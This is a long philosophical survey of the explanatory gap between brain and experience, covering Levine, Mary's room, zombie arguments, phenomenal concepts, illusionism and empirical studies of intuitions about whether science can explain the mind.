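1. When the molecules of liquid H2O have an average kinetic energy of about 7.7 × 10⁻²¹ joules, the vapour pressure equals the air pressure at sea level, and bubbles of vapour form and burst. (Chemistry)
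2. A liquid in which bubbles of vapour form and burst in this way is boiling. (The concept of boiling)
3. A liquid whose molecules have that average energy is at 100 °C. (A bridge law)
4. So H2O boils at 100 °C at sea level.
5. H2O also freezes at 0 °C, is transparent, and fills the rivers and lakes around us. (Chemistry and observation)
6. The substance around us that does all this is water. (The concept of water)
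7. So water is H2O, and water boils at 100 °C at sea level.

Lines 2 and 6 state what we mean by "boiling" and "water", so they need no experimental support. Line 3 is harder to classify. Ernest Nagel denied that anyone could reach it by analysing the word "temperature". Seeger complains that philosophers who write about the explanatory gap neglect bridge principles like line 3, although the derivation needs them for "freezing", "liquid" and every other everyday term. Some bridge principles seem to require only reasoning. Ansgar Beckermann gives the example that a substance takes the shape of its container if its molecules can roll freely over one another.

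Seeger sees a danger of circularity in justifying the bridge principles by what they explain. We believe that water is H2O because this explains how water behaves, but the explanation depends on water being H2O. According to Seeger, Levine later drops the appeal to concepts in his writings and justifies such identities by how much they explain.

Levine thinks the derivation fails for pain because our concept of pain includes how pain feels as well as its causes and effects, and facts about neurons don't imply anything about how it feels. Suppose that burns cause neural state N and that N makes people wince. If our concept of pain were only the concept of a state with these causes and effects, we could conclude that people in N are in pain, as in Kim's functional reduction.

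We can conceive of something other than H2O that behaves like water, but not, given the rest of chemistry, of H2O that doesn't behave like water. But with pain, we can apparently conceive of both pain without N and N without pain. Levine takes our ability to conceive of N without pain as a sign that we haven't explained pain. If we knew what about N made it hurt, we could no longer make sense of N occurring without any feeling.

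### What Levine does not conclude

Levine distinguishes two complaints critics might be making when they say that physicalists "leave out" experience. The first is that experiences have properties to which no physical description refers, which would make physicalism false. The second is only that physical descriptions don't explain how experiences feel. Levine accepts the second complaint but rejects the first, because he sees no guarantee that even our clearest ideas match what is possible, so N without pain may be impossible even if we can conceive of it.

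This allows physicalism to be true but gives us no reason to believe it. Levine's reason for believing it is that experiences affect what we do and believe, which is hard to understand unless experiences are physical.

One objection to Levine resembles Smart's worry about after-images. People could take the Morning Star and the Evening Star for two bodies because Venus has two properties, its morning position and its evening position. If we can think of a single brain state as two states, it too must have two properties, and one of them might be an irreducible feeling. Levine replies that neither property need be an irreducible feeling. One is the property of being what someone thinks of as "what I am feeling now", and the other is the property of being what someone thinks of as "the state that makes people wince".

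Other philosophers do infer dualism from a gap in our knowledge. Chalmers observes in *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Materialism* that several popular arguments have this form. Of the two best known, one is about a scientist called Mary and the other is about zombies.

### Mary's black-and-white room

Frank Jackson introduced Mary in 1982. She is a brilliant scientist who has lived in a black-and-white room and studied the world through a black-and-white television. She learns all the physical information there is about what happens when people see ripe tomatoes or the sky. Then she leaves the room and sees something red for the first time. Jackson thought it obvious that she would learn something, and argued as follows:

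1. Before her release, Mary knows every physical fact about seeing red.
2. On her release, she learns what it is like to see red.
3. So there was a fact about seeing red that she didn't know.
4. So not every fact is physical, and physicalism is false.

The first three lines are about Mary's knowledge, and only the last is about what exists. Physicalists have objected at every stage.

Dennett denies that Mary learns anything. According to a review of the essay collection *Phenomenal Concepts and Phenomenal Knowledge*, he thinks we can't properly imagine someone with complete physical knowledge of colour vision. In an earlier version of the story, Dennett had Mary's captors try to trick her with a bright blue banana. She isn't fooled, because she knows exactly how blue things affect her nervous system and notices that the banana is affecting her that way. This shows that Mary could recognize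 blue by its effects on her, but not that she could have known beforehand what blue would look like. Dennett is right, though, that we have little idea what someone with so much knowledge could work out.

Lawrence Nemirow and David Lewis accept that Mary learns something but deny that what she learns is a fact. In their view, she gains the ability to recognize red things by sight, to imagine red and to remember it. Similarly, someone can know everything in the manual about riding a bicycle and still have to learn to ride, and nobody concludes from this that cycling involves nonphysical facts.

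Mary surely gains these abilities, but she seems to gain something more. Earl Conee imagines Martha, who is good at visualizing a shade that lies between two she has seen. She has never seen cherry red, but is told that it lies midway between burgundy and fire red. Martha is now able to imagine cherry red, but until she does, she doesn't seem to know what it is like to see it. Jackson also objected that Mary, after her release, might wonder whether other people's experiences of red are like hers. She would be wondering about something that is true or false of those people, not about her own abilities.

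A third group of physicalists say that Mary learns an old fact in a new way. As Levine reports, Terence Horgan argued in 1984 that "physical information" can mean either information expressed in the vocabulary of physical science or information about physical things. Mary had all the physical information in the first sense before her release. She then learns something that is not physical information in that sense, but it may still be about a physical process she had already studied. Similarly, someone who knows that a meeting starts at noon may look at a clock and realize that it is starting *now*, but this is not a second fact about the meeting.

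This reply seems the most promising, since it allows Mary a genuine discovery, but it leaves physicalists to explain why her two ways of thinking are so isolated from each other. A clock was enough to connect "noon" with "now", but nothing in Mary's textbooks connected what she knew about the brain with how red looks. Many physicalists explain this isolation by appealing to special phenomenal concepts.

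In 1985, Paul Churchland accused Jackson of equivocating on "knows about". He took Jackson to be arguing that Mary knows everything about brain states but not everything about sensations, so sensations are not brain states. Churchland objected that Mary's knowledge of the brain is a mastery of true sentences, while the knowledge she lacks is a direct acquaintance with red, which may be a different way of representing the same thing in the brain. He added that the argument would count equally against dualism, because if experiences took place in a nonphysical soul, Mary could read everything about souls in her room and still not know what red was like.

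Jackson replied in 1986 that his argument didn't depend on kinds of knowledge. He said Mary didn't know everything about *other people*, since on her release she discovers what their experiences had been like all along. He also said a dualist can reject the story about souls, because a dualist needn't think that lectures in a black-and-white room could include every fact about the soul. This second point seems right, but the first assumes that Mary discovers a new fact about other people, and Horgan's reply still applies to it.

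Jackson gave up the argument in the late 1990s. He had originally accepted that the felt qualities of experience have no physical effects. If that is true, the way red looks plays no part in making Mary exclaim over it or philosophers believe that she has learned something, so their belief is poor evidence that she has. Jackson now agrees with Nemirow and Lewis that Mary gains abilities. He thinks the apparent special quality of her experience is only a property that the experience represents the tomato as having. But he still believes that if physicalism is true, someone who knew all the physical facts could in principle work out all the others.

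### Zombies

When a zombie, a physical duplicate of the cook without experience, touches a stove, the same neurons fire, the hand jerks back and the zombie shouts that it hurts, but nothing hurts. Chalmers does not think that zombies exist. His argument, in outline, is:

1. We can conceive of a world physically identical to ours in which nobody is conscious.
2. If we can conceive of such a world, it is possible.
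3. If it is possible, consciousness is something over and above the physical.
4. So physicalism is false.

The first line is about what we can conceive, and the second moves from that to what is possible. The third follows from the definition of physicalism.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Hard Problem of Consciousness*, it seems that we can easily conceive of zombies, creatures physically identical to us but without conscious experience. But Chalmers's argument requires that the description of a zombie remain free of contradiction however long and well we reason about it. Type-A materialists such as Dennett deny that it would. They argue that if pain is simply a state with certain causes and effects, then a zombie in that state is in pain, and anyone who seems to conceive of it without pain has made a mistake.

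Type-B materialists, including Levine, accept that zombies are conceivable but deny that they are possible. They can point out that it once seemed conceivable that water was not H2O, although this was never possible. In *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation*, Chalmers and Jackson (2001) reply that the comparison fails, because we could deduce that water is H2O if we knew enough about what fills the rivers and how it behaves. If zombies are conceivable but impossible, there must be a necessary connection between brains and experiences that nobody could deduce from any physical description. Chalmers and Jackson think there are no other examples of such a connection.

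Some type-B materialists accept that this connection is unique. Katalin Balog adds that a zombie could give the same argument about itself. Balog thinks the argument would then have true premises and a false conclusion, because the zombie is entirely physical, so the reasoning must be invalid. The premises are true only if the zombie is right when it calls itself conscious, at least in its own sense of the word, and Chalmers and Jackson deny that it would be. Dualists can therefore resist Balog, but only by relying on an account of what a zombie's words mean.

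Levine later gave a simpler defence. A review of *Quality and Content*, another collection, quotes him as sharing Chalmers's distaste for necessities that have no explanation. But in Levine's view, if water is H2O, there is only one substance, and there is nothing mysterious about a substance being identical to itself. The same is true of pain if pain is N. If pain really is N, this is a good answer to the charge that physicalists need a strange kind of necessity.

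In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey of professional philosophers, run by David Bourget and Chalmers, about 37% accepted or leaned towards the view that zombies are conceivable but not possible, about 24% that they are possible, and 16% that they are inconceivable. The rest gave other answers. So philosophers who find zombies conceivable outnumber those who don't by almost four to one, but most of them agree with Levine that this doesn't make zombies possible. The majority for conceivability fits the informal surveys that Chalmers (1996) mentions in *The Conscious Mind*, where people who thought that explaining the brain's functions would leave something unexplained outnumbered the others by two or three to one.

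### What a complete description would entail

According to the explanatory gap and zombie arguments, experience is an exception. The physical facts are supposed to entail the ordinary facts about water a priori, meaning that an ideal reasoner could work them out without further observation, but not the facts about pain. If the physical facts don't entail the facts about water a priori either, experience is not an exception in this respect.

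Chalmers and Jackson defend the claim about water. They don't think that microphysics entails it alone, so they start from a description of the world with four parts:

| Part of the description | Reason for including it |
|---|---|
| All the truths of microphysics, including the basic laws | These are the physical facts |
| A statement that there is nothing else | Otherwise there might also be angels |
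| A "you are here" marker that gives the reasoner's identity and the time | Otherwise the reasoner might live on a planet where a similar liquid fills the oceans |
| All the truths about what experiences are like | Concepts such as "red" and "hot" depend partly on how things look and feel |

The reasoner works out the shapes, masses and movements of larger things from the positions and masses of the particles. The last part of the description gives their look, feel and taste. The reasoner then knows where to find a clear liquid that falls as rain, what it is made of and how it behaves. Chalmers and Jackson think that anyone who has the concept of water could tell from this that the liquid is water. They see no way for the whole description to be true and this conclusion false.

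The reasoner doesn't need a definition of "water". Chalmers and Jackson compare this with a kind of example from Edmund Gettier. Smith has good evidence that Jones owns a Ford, and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones doesn't own a Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Most philosophers judge from this description that Smith's belief is true and justified but isn't knowledge, although decades of work have not produced an agreed definition of "knowledge".

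Chalmers and Jackson include the truths about experience in the description to stay neutral between two possibilities. If the whole description entails the ordinary facts, then either the other three parts already entail the truths about experience, or experience is the one thing that has to be added. Jackson came to accept the first possibility, and Chalmers accepts the second. They agree that if the second is right, we have no reductive explanation of experience.

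### Whether any reduction meets this standard

Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker argued in 1999 that reductions in science don't involve a priori entailment, so we can't fault physicalists for failing to provide it. One of their examples is a woman who doesn't know that water consists of molecules. Even with a complete theory of physics and a microphysical description of some boiling water, she can't deduce that water is boiling, because she doesn't know whether the theory is true of the liquid in her surroundings. They also imagine "ghost heat", a nonphysical substance that does everything molecular motion does. In a world that had both, heat would not simply be molecular motion, and no truth of microphysics rules out such a world.

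Chalmers and Jackson use the additions to microphysics to answer these examples. The "you are here" marker connects the theory with the woman's surroundings, and the statement that nothing else exists rules out ghost heat. This seems fair, because nobody would say that science had failed to explain water just because a textbook doesn't mention where its reader lives.

Block and Stalnaker's deeper objection is that when we apply concepts to imaginary cases, we rely not only on reasoning but also on theories and methods absorbed from science, such as a preference for simple explanations. A chemist who classes an imaginary liquid as water may be relying on a belief, supported by experience, that nature is fairly simple. In that case, we can't know by reasoning alone that "if the world is like this, water is H2O".

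Chalmers and Jackson reply that beliefs about the world, such as that it is simple, may have shaped our concepts without being evidence for how we apply them. A reasoner given a complete description of the world could work out whether it is simple, and so wouldn't have to assume it. We can also apply our concepts to an imaginary world that is not simple, where the belief would be false and so couldn't justify what we say about that world. This reply is strong if the description contains all the relevant evidence, but Block and Stalnaker dispute something close to this.

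In *H2O, 'Water', and Transparent Reduction*, Polger defends Block and Stalnaker. He points out that nobody has ever carried out a complete reduction of water, as both sides agree. Chalmers and Jackson offer a recipe for one, which relies on statements such as "if H2O is the waterish stuff around here, then water is H2O". This sounds like something we could know just by understanding the words, but "waterish" is short for a very long physical specification. If we replace it with the letter Ω, the statement becomes "if H2O is the Ω stuff around here, then water is H2O", which sounds much less obvious. Polger also argues that even if the recipe works for water, Chalmers and Jackson still have to show that there is no other way to explain something reductively.

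The first point is weaker than it looks, because replacing a description with a letter makes almost any statement sound less obvious. The second is stronger, because scientists convinced people that water is H2O without the derivation Chalmers and Jackson describe. They admit that scientists rarely discover identities by deducing them, but think an explanation succeeds only if the facts are deducible in principle.

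Ausonio Marras, who thinks Kim's functional model is a version of Ernest Nagel's, reaches a conclusion like Block and Stalnaker's. He argues that no reductive explanation in science should require a priori entailment. Marras thinks that scientists have to find out whether consciousness is reducible, and that philosophers can't settle the question by studying concepts.

*Can Reductive Explanations Be Constructed A Priori?*, a chapter of the book *The Material Mind*, argues that the problem lies in explaining large things by their small parts. Water, for instance, is transparent because of which wavelengths it absorbs. If we knew that being transparent means letting light through, and knew which property of water does this, we could connect the two by reasoning alone. But that property belongs to the water as a whole, and according to the chapter, explaining it by what single molecules do always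 requires empirical knowledge. To link temperature with mechanics, for example, physicists use the idea of an "ensemble" of systems, which doesn't appear in any description of individual particles.

Chalmers and Jackson can accept this without giving up the contrast with experience. They say that the physical description could include every truth physicists can state about large things as well as small ones. The chapter objects that this makes the claim that *microphysics* entails everything else trivial. The objection is right, but if we give the reasoner all of physics at every scale, it looks much easier to deduce that water boils and no easier to deduce that a burn hurts.

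Block and Stalnaker may therefore have shown that a priori entailment from microphysics is too strict a requirement for reduction. But a standard relaxed just enough to let water be reduced to H2O would not obviously let pain be reduced to a brain state. To reduce pain, physicalists have to accept identities between brain states and experiences that can't be deduced from any other facts. Many say that identities need no explanation. Chalmers and Jackson answer that even "Mark Twain is Samuel Clemens" follows from other facts, such as who wrote *Huckleberry Finn* and under what name. An identity that followed from nothing else would play exactly the same role in explanations as a property dualist's law connecting brain states to experiences.

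This is a good argument that we would still lack the kind of explanation we have for water, but it doesn't yet show that pain is nonphysical. Rowlands (2001), in *Consciousness and supervenience*, objects that Chalmers conflates the claim that the physical facts determine the facts about consciousness with the claim that we could "read off" the facts about consciousness from the physical facts. Chalmers and Jackson also argue that any necessary connection in nature must be deducible in principle, but a physicalist who accepts Levine's view of identity will not grant this.

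### Whether there are gaps everywhere

Another way to make experience less exceptional is to argue that explanatory gaps are common, as Steven Horst does in *Beyond Reduction* (2007). He thinks philosophers of mind have relied on an outdated picture in which scientists routinely derive one science from another and the mind is the only exception. Philosophers of science have largely abandoned that picture because strict reductions are rare, even within the physical sciences. If every failure of reduction led to dualism, we would need to accept many more kinds of thing than mind and matter.

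Horst is right that physicalists and dualists have both exaggerated how much scientists have reduced. But some of the failures he has in mind concern whole theories. A theory of money, for example, can resist reduction even if nobody doubts that each thing it covers is physical. With pain, there is still a gap between the physical facts and the experience when we consider only a single case, such as one cook's burn.

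Jonathan Schaffer's argument avoids this reply because it is about single cases. In *The Ground Between the Gaps* (2017), he argues that we can't deduce even the existence of a molecule from its atoms without a linking principle. If two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom are bonded in the right arrangement, we can conclude that there is also a water molecule only by assuming that atoms arranged like this make up a further object. Some philosophers deny this assumption and believe only in the smallest particles, and even if they are wrong, they don't contradict themselves.

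We also need a principle to work out what the molecule is like. The principle that its mass is the sum of the masses of its atoms is only approximately true, though it may seem self-evident. The molecule is lighter than that sum by less than one part in a billion, because the atoms gave off energy when they bonded. Chalmers and Jackson acknowledge a worry about this principle and suggest adding any principles of this kind to the physical description.

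Schaffer thinks that these are principles of grounding, the relation in which more basic facts make less basic ones obtain. The atoms and their arrangement ground the molecule's existence. He thinks a physicalist can likewise say that brain states ground experiences, according to principles that we could not discover by reasoning alone. If needing such a principle doesn't make molecules nonphysical, it shouldn't make pain nonphysical.

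The usual reply is that these gaps differ in kind. A few general principles about parts and wholes would cover molecules, tables and planets, but we couldn't use them to work out which brain states hurt and which itch. The gaps also differ in what a denial would leave out. A philosopher who accepts every fact about the atoms but denies that there are molecules still agrees with chemists about what any instrument will show, and disagrees only about how many objects there are. Someone who accepted every fact about the cook's brain but denied that the burn hurt would be leaving out something that matters a great deal to the cook.

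Schaffer can accept these differences, because he claims only that both cases need a principle, not that the principles are equally obvious. His claim undermines any argument that infers dualism directly from a missing entailment. But a property dualist's laws would also link brain states to experiences, so to prefer Schaffer's view, we need some reason to think that the brain grounds pain rather than producing it as something new.

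## Explaining why experience seems irreducible

Some physicalists accept that experience seems to be something over and above the brain, and they try to explain why. Suppose the cook's pain is a brain process, but the way people think about their own experiences would stop them from seeing this even if they knew everything about the brain. Physicalists should then expect experience to seem like something more than a brain process, and the fact that it does would be poor evidence for dualism.

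Physicalists have explained why experience seems irreducible in two ways. Many hold that pain really has a felt character, which is physical, and that it seems irreducible because of the concepts we use to think about it. Illusionists hold that pain has no such character and that we just have a strong tendency to judge that it does.

### Thinking about a pain by feeling it

A phenomenal concept is a concept a person uses to think of an experience by having or recalling it. A cook who touches a hot stove a second time and thinks "that feeling again" is using one. The cook doesn't need to know anything about nerves to think this.

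Brian Loar gave the best-known account of these concepts in 1990, arguing that they are recognitional. In *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*, Chalmers (2006) illustrates the idea with a cactus. A hiker may recognize a kind of cactus as "one of those" without knowing its name, while a botanist thinks of the same kind by its scientific classification. Nobody could discover just by thinking that the two concepts refer to the same kind of cactus.

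The hiker recognizes the cactus by how it looks, but a different plant could look the same. Loar held that phenomenal concepts are more direct, because we recognize a pain by how it feels, and that feeling is what the concept refers to. An identity theorist who accepts this can agree with Kripke that whatever feels like pain is pain, and still say that the feeling is a neural state.

David Papineau compares phenomenal concepts to quotation marks. A quotation contains the words it refers to, and a thought that uses a phenomenal concept of pain similarly contains the pain it refers to. A neurologist who thinks of the same pain as a neural state also refers to it, but the neurologist's thought contains no sample of the pain, so it may seem to leave the pain out. Ned Block and Katalin Balog have defended similar accounts. Christopher Hill emphasizes instead that we use different mental faculties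 to apply phenomenal and physical concepts.

On any of these accounts, someone who knew everything about the cook's brain could still think that, in the words of *The Phenomenal Concept Strategy*, "all that might be true" and yet this feeling might be absent. The thought would make sense even if the feeling were a brain process.

### Carruthers's argument

Peter Carruthers uses phenomenal concepts to argue, in *Reductive explanation and the ‘explanatory gap’*, that nothing in principle prevents a reductive explanation of experience. He begins by granting Chalmers and Jackson their strict standard for such explanations:

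1. To explain something reductively, we must be able to work it out by reasoning from the physical facts, given where we are in the world and that nothing else exists.
2. We can do this for heat because our concept of heat is largely about what hot things do, such as damaging skin and making plants wilt, and fast-moving molecules do these things.
3. A purely recognitional concept, such as "this feeling", has no connection with what the feeling does. No description of the brain will therefore allow us to conclude that *this feeling* is present.
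4. But we can also describe experiences in other terms. They are states that people recognize by introspection, that are too finely graded for words to capture, and that people take to be private and indescribable.
5. A theory of how the brain represents the world and its own states could explain everything in that description.
6. The theory could also explain why people have purely recognitional concepts, and therefore why they always find a gap.
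7. Nothing that needs explaining would then be left.

The argument works only if we are allowed to change the description between lines 3 and 4. Carruthers points out that scientists often do this. Astronomers used to ask why the sun and stars move across the sky, but ended up explaining why they *appear* to move. The Earth rotates, and we judge motion relative to the ground.

He adds that no explanation has to cover a fact under every description. If he holds up five fingers, their number is also the smallest prime greater than three. This describes the same fact in different words, and there are endlessly many such descriptions.

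Carruthers wants more than the identity between experiences and brain states that satisfies some physicalists. He agrees with Chalmers and Jackson that the identity alone would explain little more than when our experiences occur. We also want to know why they seem private and indescribable. His proposal assumes that neuroscientists can explain, without mentioning experience, how brain states represent things. Searle, for one, denies this.

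The example of the fingers is less helpful than it looks. Anyone who knows some arithmetic can get from "five" to "the smallest prime greater than three", but nobody can get from a description of the cook's neurons to "this feeling", which is why people ask for an explanation. Carruthers himself notes that astronomers can explain everything we still believe about the sun, whereas the cook will go on believing that burns feel like *this*, and the explanation won't cover that belief. He replies that some questions, such as "Why am I lucky?", turn out not to need an answer. That may be right about luck, but "Why does it feel like this?" still seems to need one. Lines 1 to 6 give a plausible account of why we would find a gap, but line 7 is close to the point in dispute.

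### Chalmers's dilemma

Chalmers thinks that relying on phenomenal concepts is perhaps the most attractive option for a physicalist, but that no version can succeed. Let P be all the physical facts, and let C be whatever feature of our concepts is supposed to produce the gap. Let E be our epistemic situation, meaning what we believe about our experiences and whether those beliefs are true and justified. The physicalist wants P to explain C and C to explain E. Chalmers argues:

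1. We can conceive of P without E.
2. So we can conceive of P without C, or of C without E.
3. If we can conceive of P without C, then P doesn't explain C.
4. If we can conceive of C without E, then C doesn't explain E.
5. So either P doesn't explain C, or C doesn't explain E.

The argument needs zombies only to be conceivable, which most physicalists who appeal to phenomenal concepts accept.

Chalmers supports line 1 by imagining a zombie version of Mary, the scientist in the black-and-white room. When Zombie Mary sees a tomato, she gains the ability to sort red things from others. She may also learn something she could express as "I am in this state now". But she doesn't seem to learn anything like what Mary learns about how red looks, because she has no experience of red.

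Papineau's account illustrates the dilemma. Suppose engineers build a system that can insert one of its internal states into the thought "that state: …". If they replaced the state with another that had the same effects, we wouldn't expect the system to notice. It would know that it was in "that state" but not what the state was like. This version of the account can be explained in physical terms, but it doesn't explain Mary's discovery. If we instead assume that the inserted state is a felt experience, we can understand how the thinker knows what it is like, but we haven't explained the experience itself.

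### Physicalist answers to the dilemma

A physicalist can admit that the physical facts don't explain the special features of phenomenal concepts in the way Chalmers requires. If experiences are identical to brain states and the identity needs no explanation, perhaps these features are also identical to something in the brain. Chalmers considers this the most reasonable answer, but he points out that it makes the appeal to phenomenal concepts redundant, because someone already entitled to unexplained identities could have simply identified pain with a brain state.

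Balog answers that zombies might share our situation. She imagines "Yogis", people who can directly recognize some of their own brain states even though being in those states doesn't feel like anything. If Yogis could do this, so could zombies, and a zombie's word "conscious" could truly describe one of its brain states. Chalmers replies that a Yogi would learn only that a certain sort of brain state is that sort of brain state. Once the Yogi had found out which brain state it was, he would have nothing left to ask, whereas we could find out which brain state goes with seeing red and still wonder about the way red looks. Chalmers seems right, and if so, direct recognition alone isn't enough to produce the puzzle.

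Murillo-Lara objects to the second half of the dilemma. Zombies are defined as lacking a kind of mental state that we have. If sharing our epistemic situation requires having all our psychological attributes, then zombies fail to share it by definition, and their failure would be little evidence about whether a feature of our concepts explains the gap.

Others say that phenomenal concepts explain only why we can't infer beliefs about feelings from beliefs about neurons, which would be true of a zombie's beliefs too. Chalmers accepts that this can be explained physically, but he thinks it doesn't address the dualists' argument, which relies on what Mary comes to *know*, not just on what she comes to believe.

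This concession is more useful to physicalists than Chalmers allows. People usually become convinced of the gap by trying and failing to derive the feeling from facts about the brain. If they would fail whether or not the feeling is a brain process, the failure favours neither dualism nor physicalism. Physicalists still need another reason to believe that pain is a brain process, such as the fact that pain makes the cook wince.

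### Illusionism

Illusionists think these physicalists concede too much by accepting that there is a felt character to explain. In *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness* (2016), Keith Frankish, who named the view, compares our options to those of someone watching a performer who seems to bend spoons by thought. The observer could accept that the power is real and either revise physics or look for a known force, such as electromagnetism, that explains it. Or the observer could conclude that it is a trick and find out how the performer does it. Frankish recommends that we treat the felt properties of experience as a trick.

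On this view, when the cook touches the stove, a complicated brain state registers the damage, seizes the cook's attention and sets off a strong urge to find cold water. The cook's introspection leaves out detail and represents the whole state as one simple quality, the hurting. The brain state and its effects are real, but nothing in the cook has the simple quality.

Daniel Dennett compares introspection to a computer screen. A user can drag a file into a folder and get the right result even though the machine contains no little folders. Nicholas Humphrey compares a brain state to an object Richard Gregory built, which looks like an impossible triangle from only one angle and like an ungainly construction from every other. Introspection may be the one angle from which a brain state seems to have a felt quality.

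Illusionism differs from the view, held by many physicalists, that a pain has a real felt quality which we mistakenly think is private, indescribable or independent of everything else. Frankish doubts that anything distinctive would be left of the quality without those features. He also thinks phenomenal concepts don't help. If the cook's concept is only of *something* going on, as Smart suggested, we can easily suppose that it is physical, but there is also no reason for the puzzle to arise. If the concept is of a feeling, physicalists must still explain how a feeling could be physical.

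Illusionists replace the hard problem with what Frankish calls the illusion problem, which is to explain why people judge that their experiences have felt qualities and why they are so sure of it. Judging is something the brain does, so neuroscientists can look for the mechanism as they would for memory. In Chalmers's terms this is an easy problem, although nobody has solved it.

The main argument for illusionism starts from a claim that many dualists accept, that physical processes in the brain can explain everything people say about their experiences, including their insistence that these are more than physical. A zombie would insist on it just as firmly. If we could fully explain reports of ghosts without supposing that ghosts exist, the reports would no longer be evidence of ghosts. In the same way, Frankish argues, our conviction that we have nonphysical feelings is no evidence that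 we do. This is a serious problem for dualists who think feelings have no effects, but less of one for identity theorists, who say that the feeling is one of the brain processes that produce the conviction. Frankish's reply to them relies more on the claim that nobody has explained what a physical feeling would be.

### If it seems to hurt, doesn't it hurt?

The usual objection is that experience is the one thing we can't be under an illusion about. A stick in water can look bent without being bent, but if a burn seems to hurt, it does hurt. Searle makes a version of this objection when he says that with consciousness the appearance is the reality.

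Frankish replies that "seems" is ambiguous. Seeming to be in pain can mean having an experience that feels like pain, and in that sense it is the same as being in pain. Illusionists instead mean that the cook's brain represents the cook as having a felt quality. A representation doesn't need to have the property it represents, just as the word "red" doesn't need to be red. It represents pain because of its causes and its role in the cook's thinking, neither of which has to feel like anything.

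This reply shows that illusionism isn't simply contradictory. However, the comparisons that make illusionism attractive all involve ordinary experience. Someone who sees Gregory's object as an impossible triangle is having a visual experience. Illusionists have to explain an illusion that at no stage involves experience in the critics' sense. They also have to explain why people find the theory so hard to believe. People who measure the lines in a visual illusion readily accept that they are equal, even though they still look unequal, but someone with a burned hand finds it much harder to accept that nothing has the quality of hurting.

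Chalmers thinks that we are directly acquainted with our experiences, without relying on any representation that could be mistaken. Frankish answers that we still have to represent a feeling to think or talk about it. Any certainty that came from acquaintance would be lost at that point, so it couldn't be what makes us say we are certain. This seems correct about what we say, but defenders of acquaintance will reply that the cook's evidence for the pain is the pain itself, whatever the cook says about it. In *Not Disillusioned* (2016), a reply to critics, Frankish says that treating felt qualities as something any theory must explain begs the question, because their existence is what is in dispute.

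Some realists define experience by example to avoid disputed descriptions of it, such as "private" or "nonphysical". Tasting coffee, feeling a burn and having a vivid dream are experiences, while the release of growth hormone is not. But illusionists can agree that the examples have something in common that hormone release lacks, and say that they are all brain states of a kind that introspection misrepresents. In a summary that Frankish checked in September 2025, Closer To Truth describes illusionism as accepting that conscious experiences are real and denying only that they have the mysterious properties philosophers often ascribe to them. Defining experience by example therefore doesn't refute illusionism, though it may narrow the disagreement.

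James Tartaglia agrees with Frankish that a physicalist has to be an illusionist, but rejects physicalism. In *What Is at Stake in Illusionism*, he argues that physicalist illusionism takes away any rational basis for our judgements about consciousness and undermines the evidence from which we built our picture of the physical world. A physicist, for example, learns about molecules by looking at instruments. Illusionists can reply that looking at an instrument gives the physicist information whether or not it comes with a felt quality. The worry about evidence is therefore less damaging than it first appears, unless evidence has to be felt.

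Frankish (2019), in *The meta-problem is the problem of consciousness*, asks what would be left to explain if we had explained all our intuitions about experience without mentioning felt qualities. Realists will say that the experience itself would be left. Frankish thinks they would then need to justify their confidence that it exists. Such an explanation would put illusionists in a strong position, but they have yet to produce it, just as identity theorists have yet to produce a complete neuroscience of pain.

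### What people think science can explain

Both replies assume that people have a persistent sense that experience is beyond physical explanation. Gottlieb and Lombrozo (2018) studied something close to this in *Can Science Explain the Human Mind*. They recruited 317 people online and listed 46 mental phenomena, including falling in love, reaching for objects and having headaches. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that science could one day fully explain each one. Separate groups of about 50 then rated the phenomena on other features, such as complexity.

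The best predictor of doubt was whether a phenomenon involved a subjective feeling that only the person having it could know. People were also more doubtful about phenomena they thought involved conscious will or were unique to humans, but complexity made almost no difference.

That predictor combined several ideas, so the researchers separated them in a second study, with 218 people. The table gives the correlation of each idea with agreement that science could explain the phenomenon, then its effect with the other two held constant. Negative numbers mean people were more doubtful.

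| | Correlation | Effect with the others held constant |
|---|---|---|
| **Only the person can truly know it is happening** | −0.73 | −0.46 |
| **The person can know it by introspection** | −0.69 | −0.32 |
| **There is a feeling of what it is like** | −0.64 | −0.07 (not statistically significant) |

Whether a phenomenon has a felt quality therefore predicted little once the researchers controlled for how people know about it. This is roughly what Carruthers and the illusionists would expect, since they trace the gap to our special way of knowing our own states. But the three ratings were closely correlated, which makes their effects hard to separate. A dualist can also say that we know experiences in this special way because experiences themselves are special.

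Participants were not generally hostile to science. In a later study with 92 phenomena, the average rating was above the midpoint of 4 both in an online sample (4.76) and among 299 students who had taken four psychology courses on average (4.83). The number of courses students had taken made no difference to their ratings.

It is hard to tell from these ratings what people think about philosophical reduction. Someone who doubts that science will fully explain love may think feelings are nonphysical, or may only doubt that anyone will ever predict who will fall in love with whom. Someone who expects science to fully explain headaches may be thinking only of their causes.

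### The appeal of irrelevant neuroscience

Other experiments suggest that people can be too easily satisfied by explanations that mention the brain. In 2008 Deena Weisberg and colleagues published *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, in which people rated explanations of psychological findings. Good explanations gave a reason for the finding, while bad ones only restated it. Half of each kind also included a statement about the brain that added nothing to the reasoning. The raters were novices (81 of them, according to *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*), neuroscience students and experts. The novices and students found explanations more satisfying with the irrelevant neuroscience, especially when the explanations were bad, but the experts did not.

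Discover's *Critiquing a Classic* puts the effect at about one point on a scale from −3 to +3, and notes that the groups may have differed in ways other than their knowledge of neuroscience.

The effect might come from something special about the brain or from a general liking for explanations in terms of smaller parts. *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect*, by Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor, tested this with 259 people and findings from six sciences. One finding was that male anole lizards, which bob their heads to attract females, also do so when only other males are nearby. A good explanation was that the males are defending their territory, and a bad one was that males commonly bob their heads in the mating season. In the reductive versions, the researchers added that aggression goes with higher testosterone, which experts agreed didn't improve the explanation.

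Each participant rated 12 explanations, either all with such additions or all without them. On a scale from −3 to +3, the average rating was 1.26 with the additions and 1.04 without. The difference between good explanations (1.76) and bad ones (0.53) was much larger. The additions raised ratings most clearly in psychology. Ratings were also higher with them in physics, chemistry, biology and neuroscience, but these differences were only marginally significant, and in social science the additions lowered ratings. Among online participants, the additions raised the average for bad explanations from 0.52 to 0.99, but for good ones only from 1.71 to 1.80.

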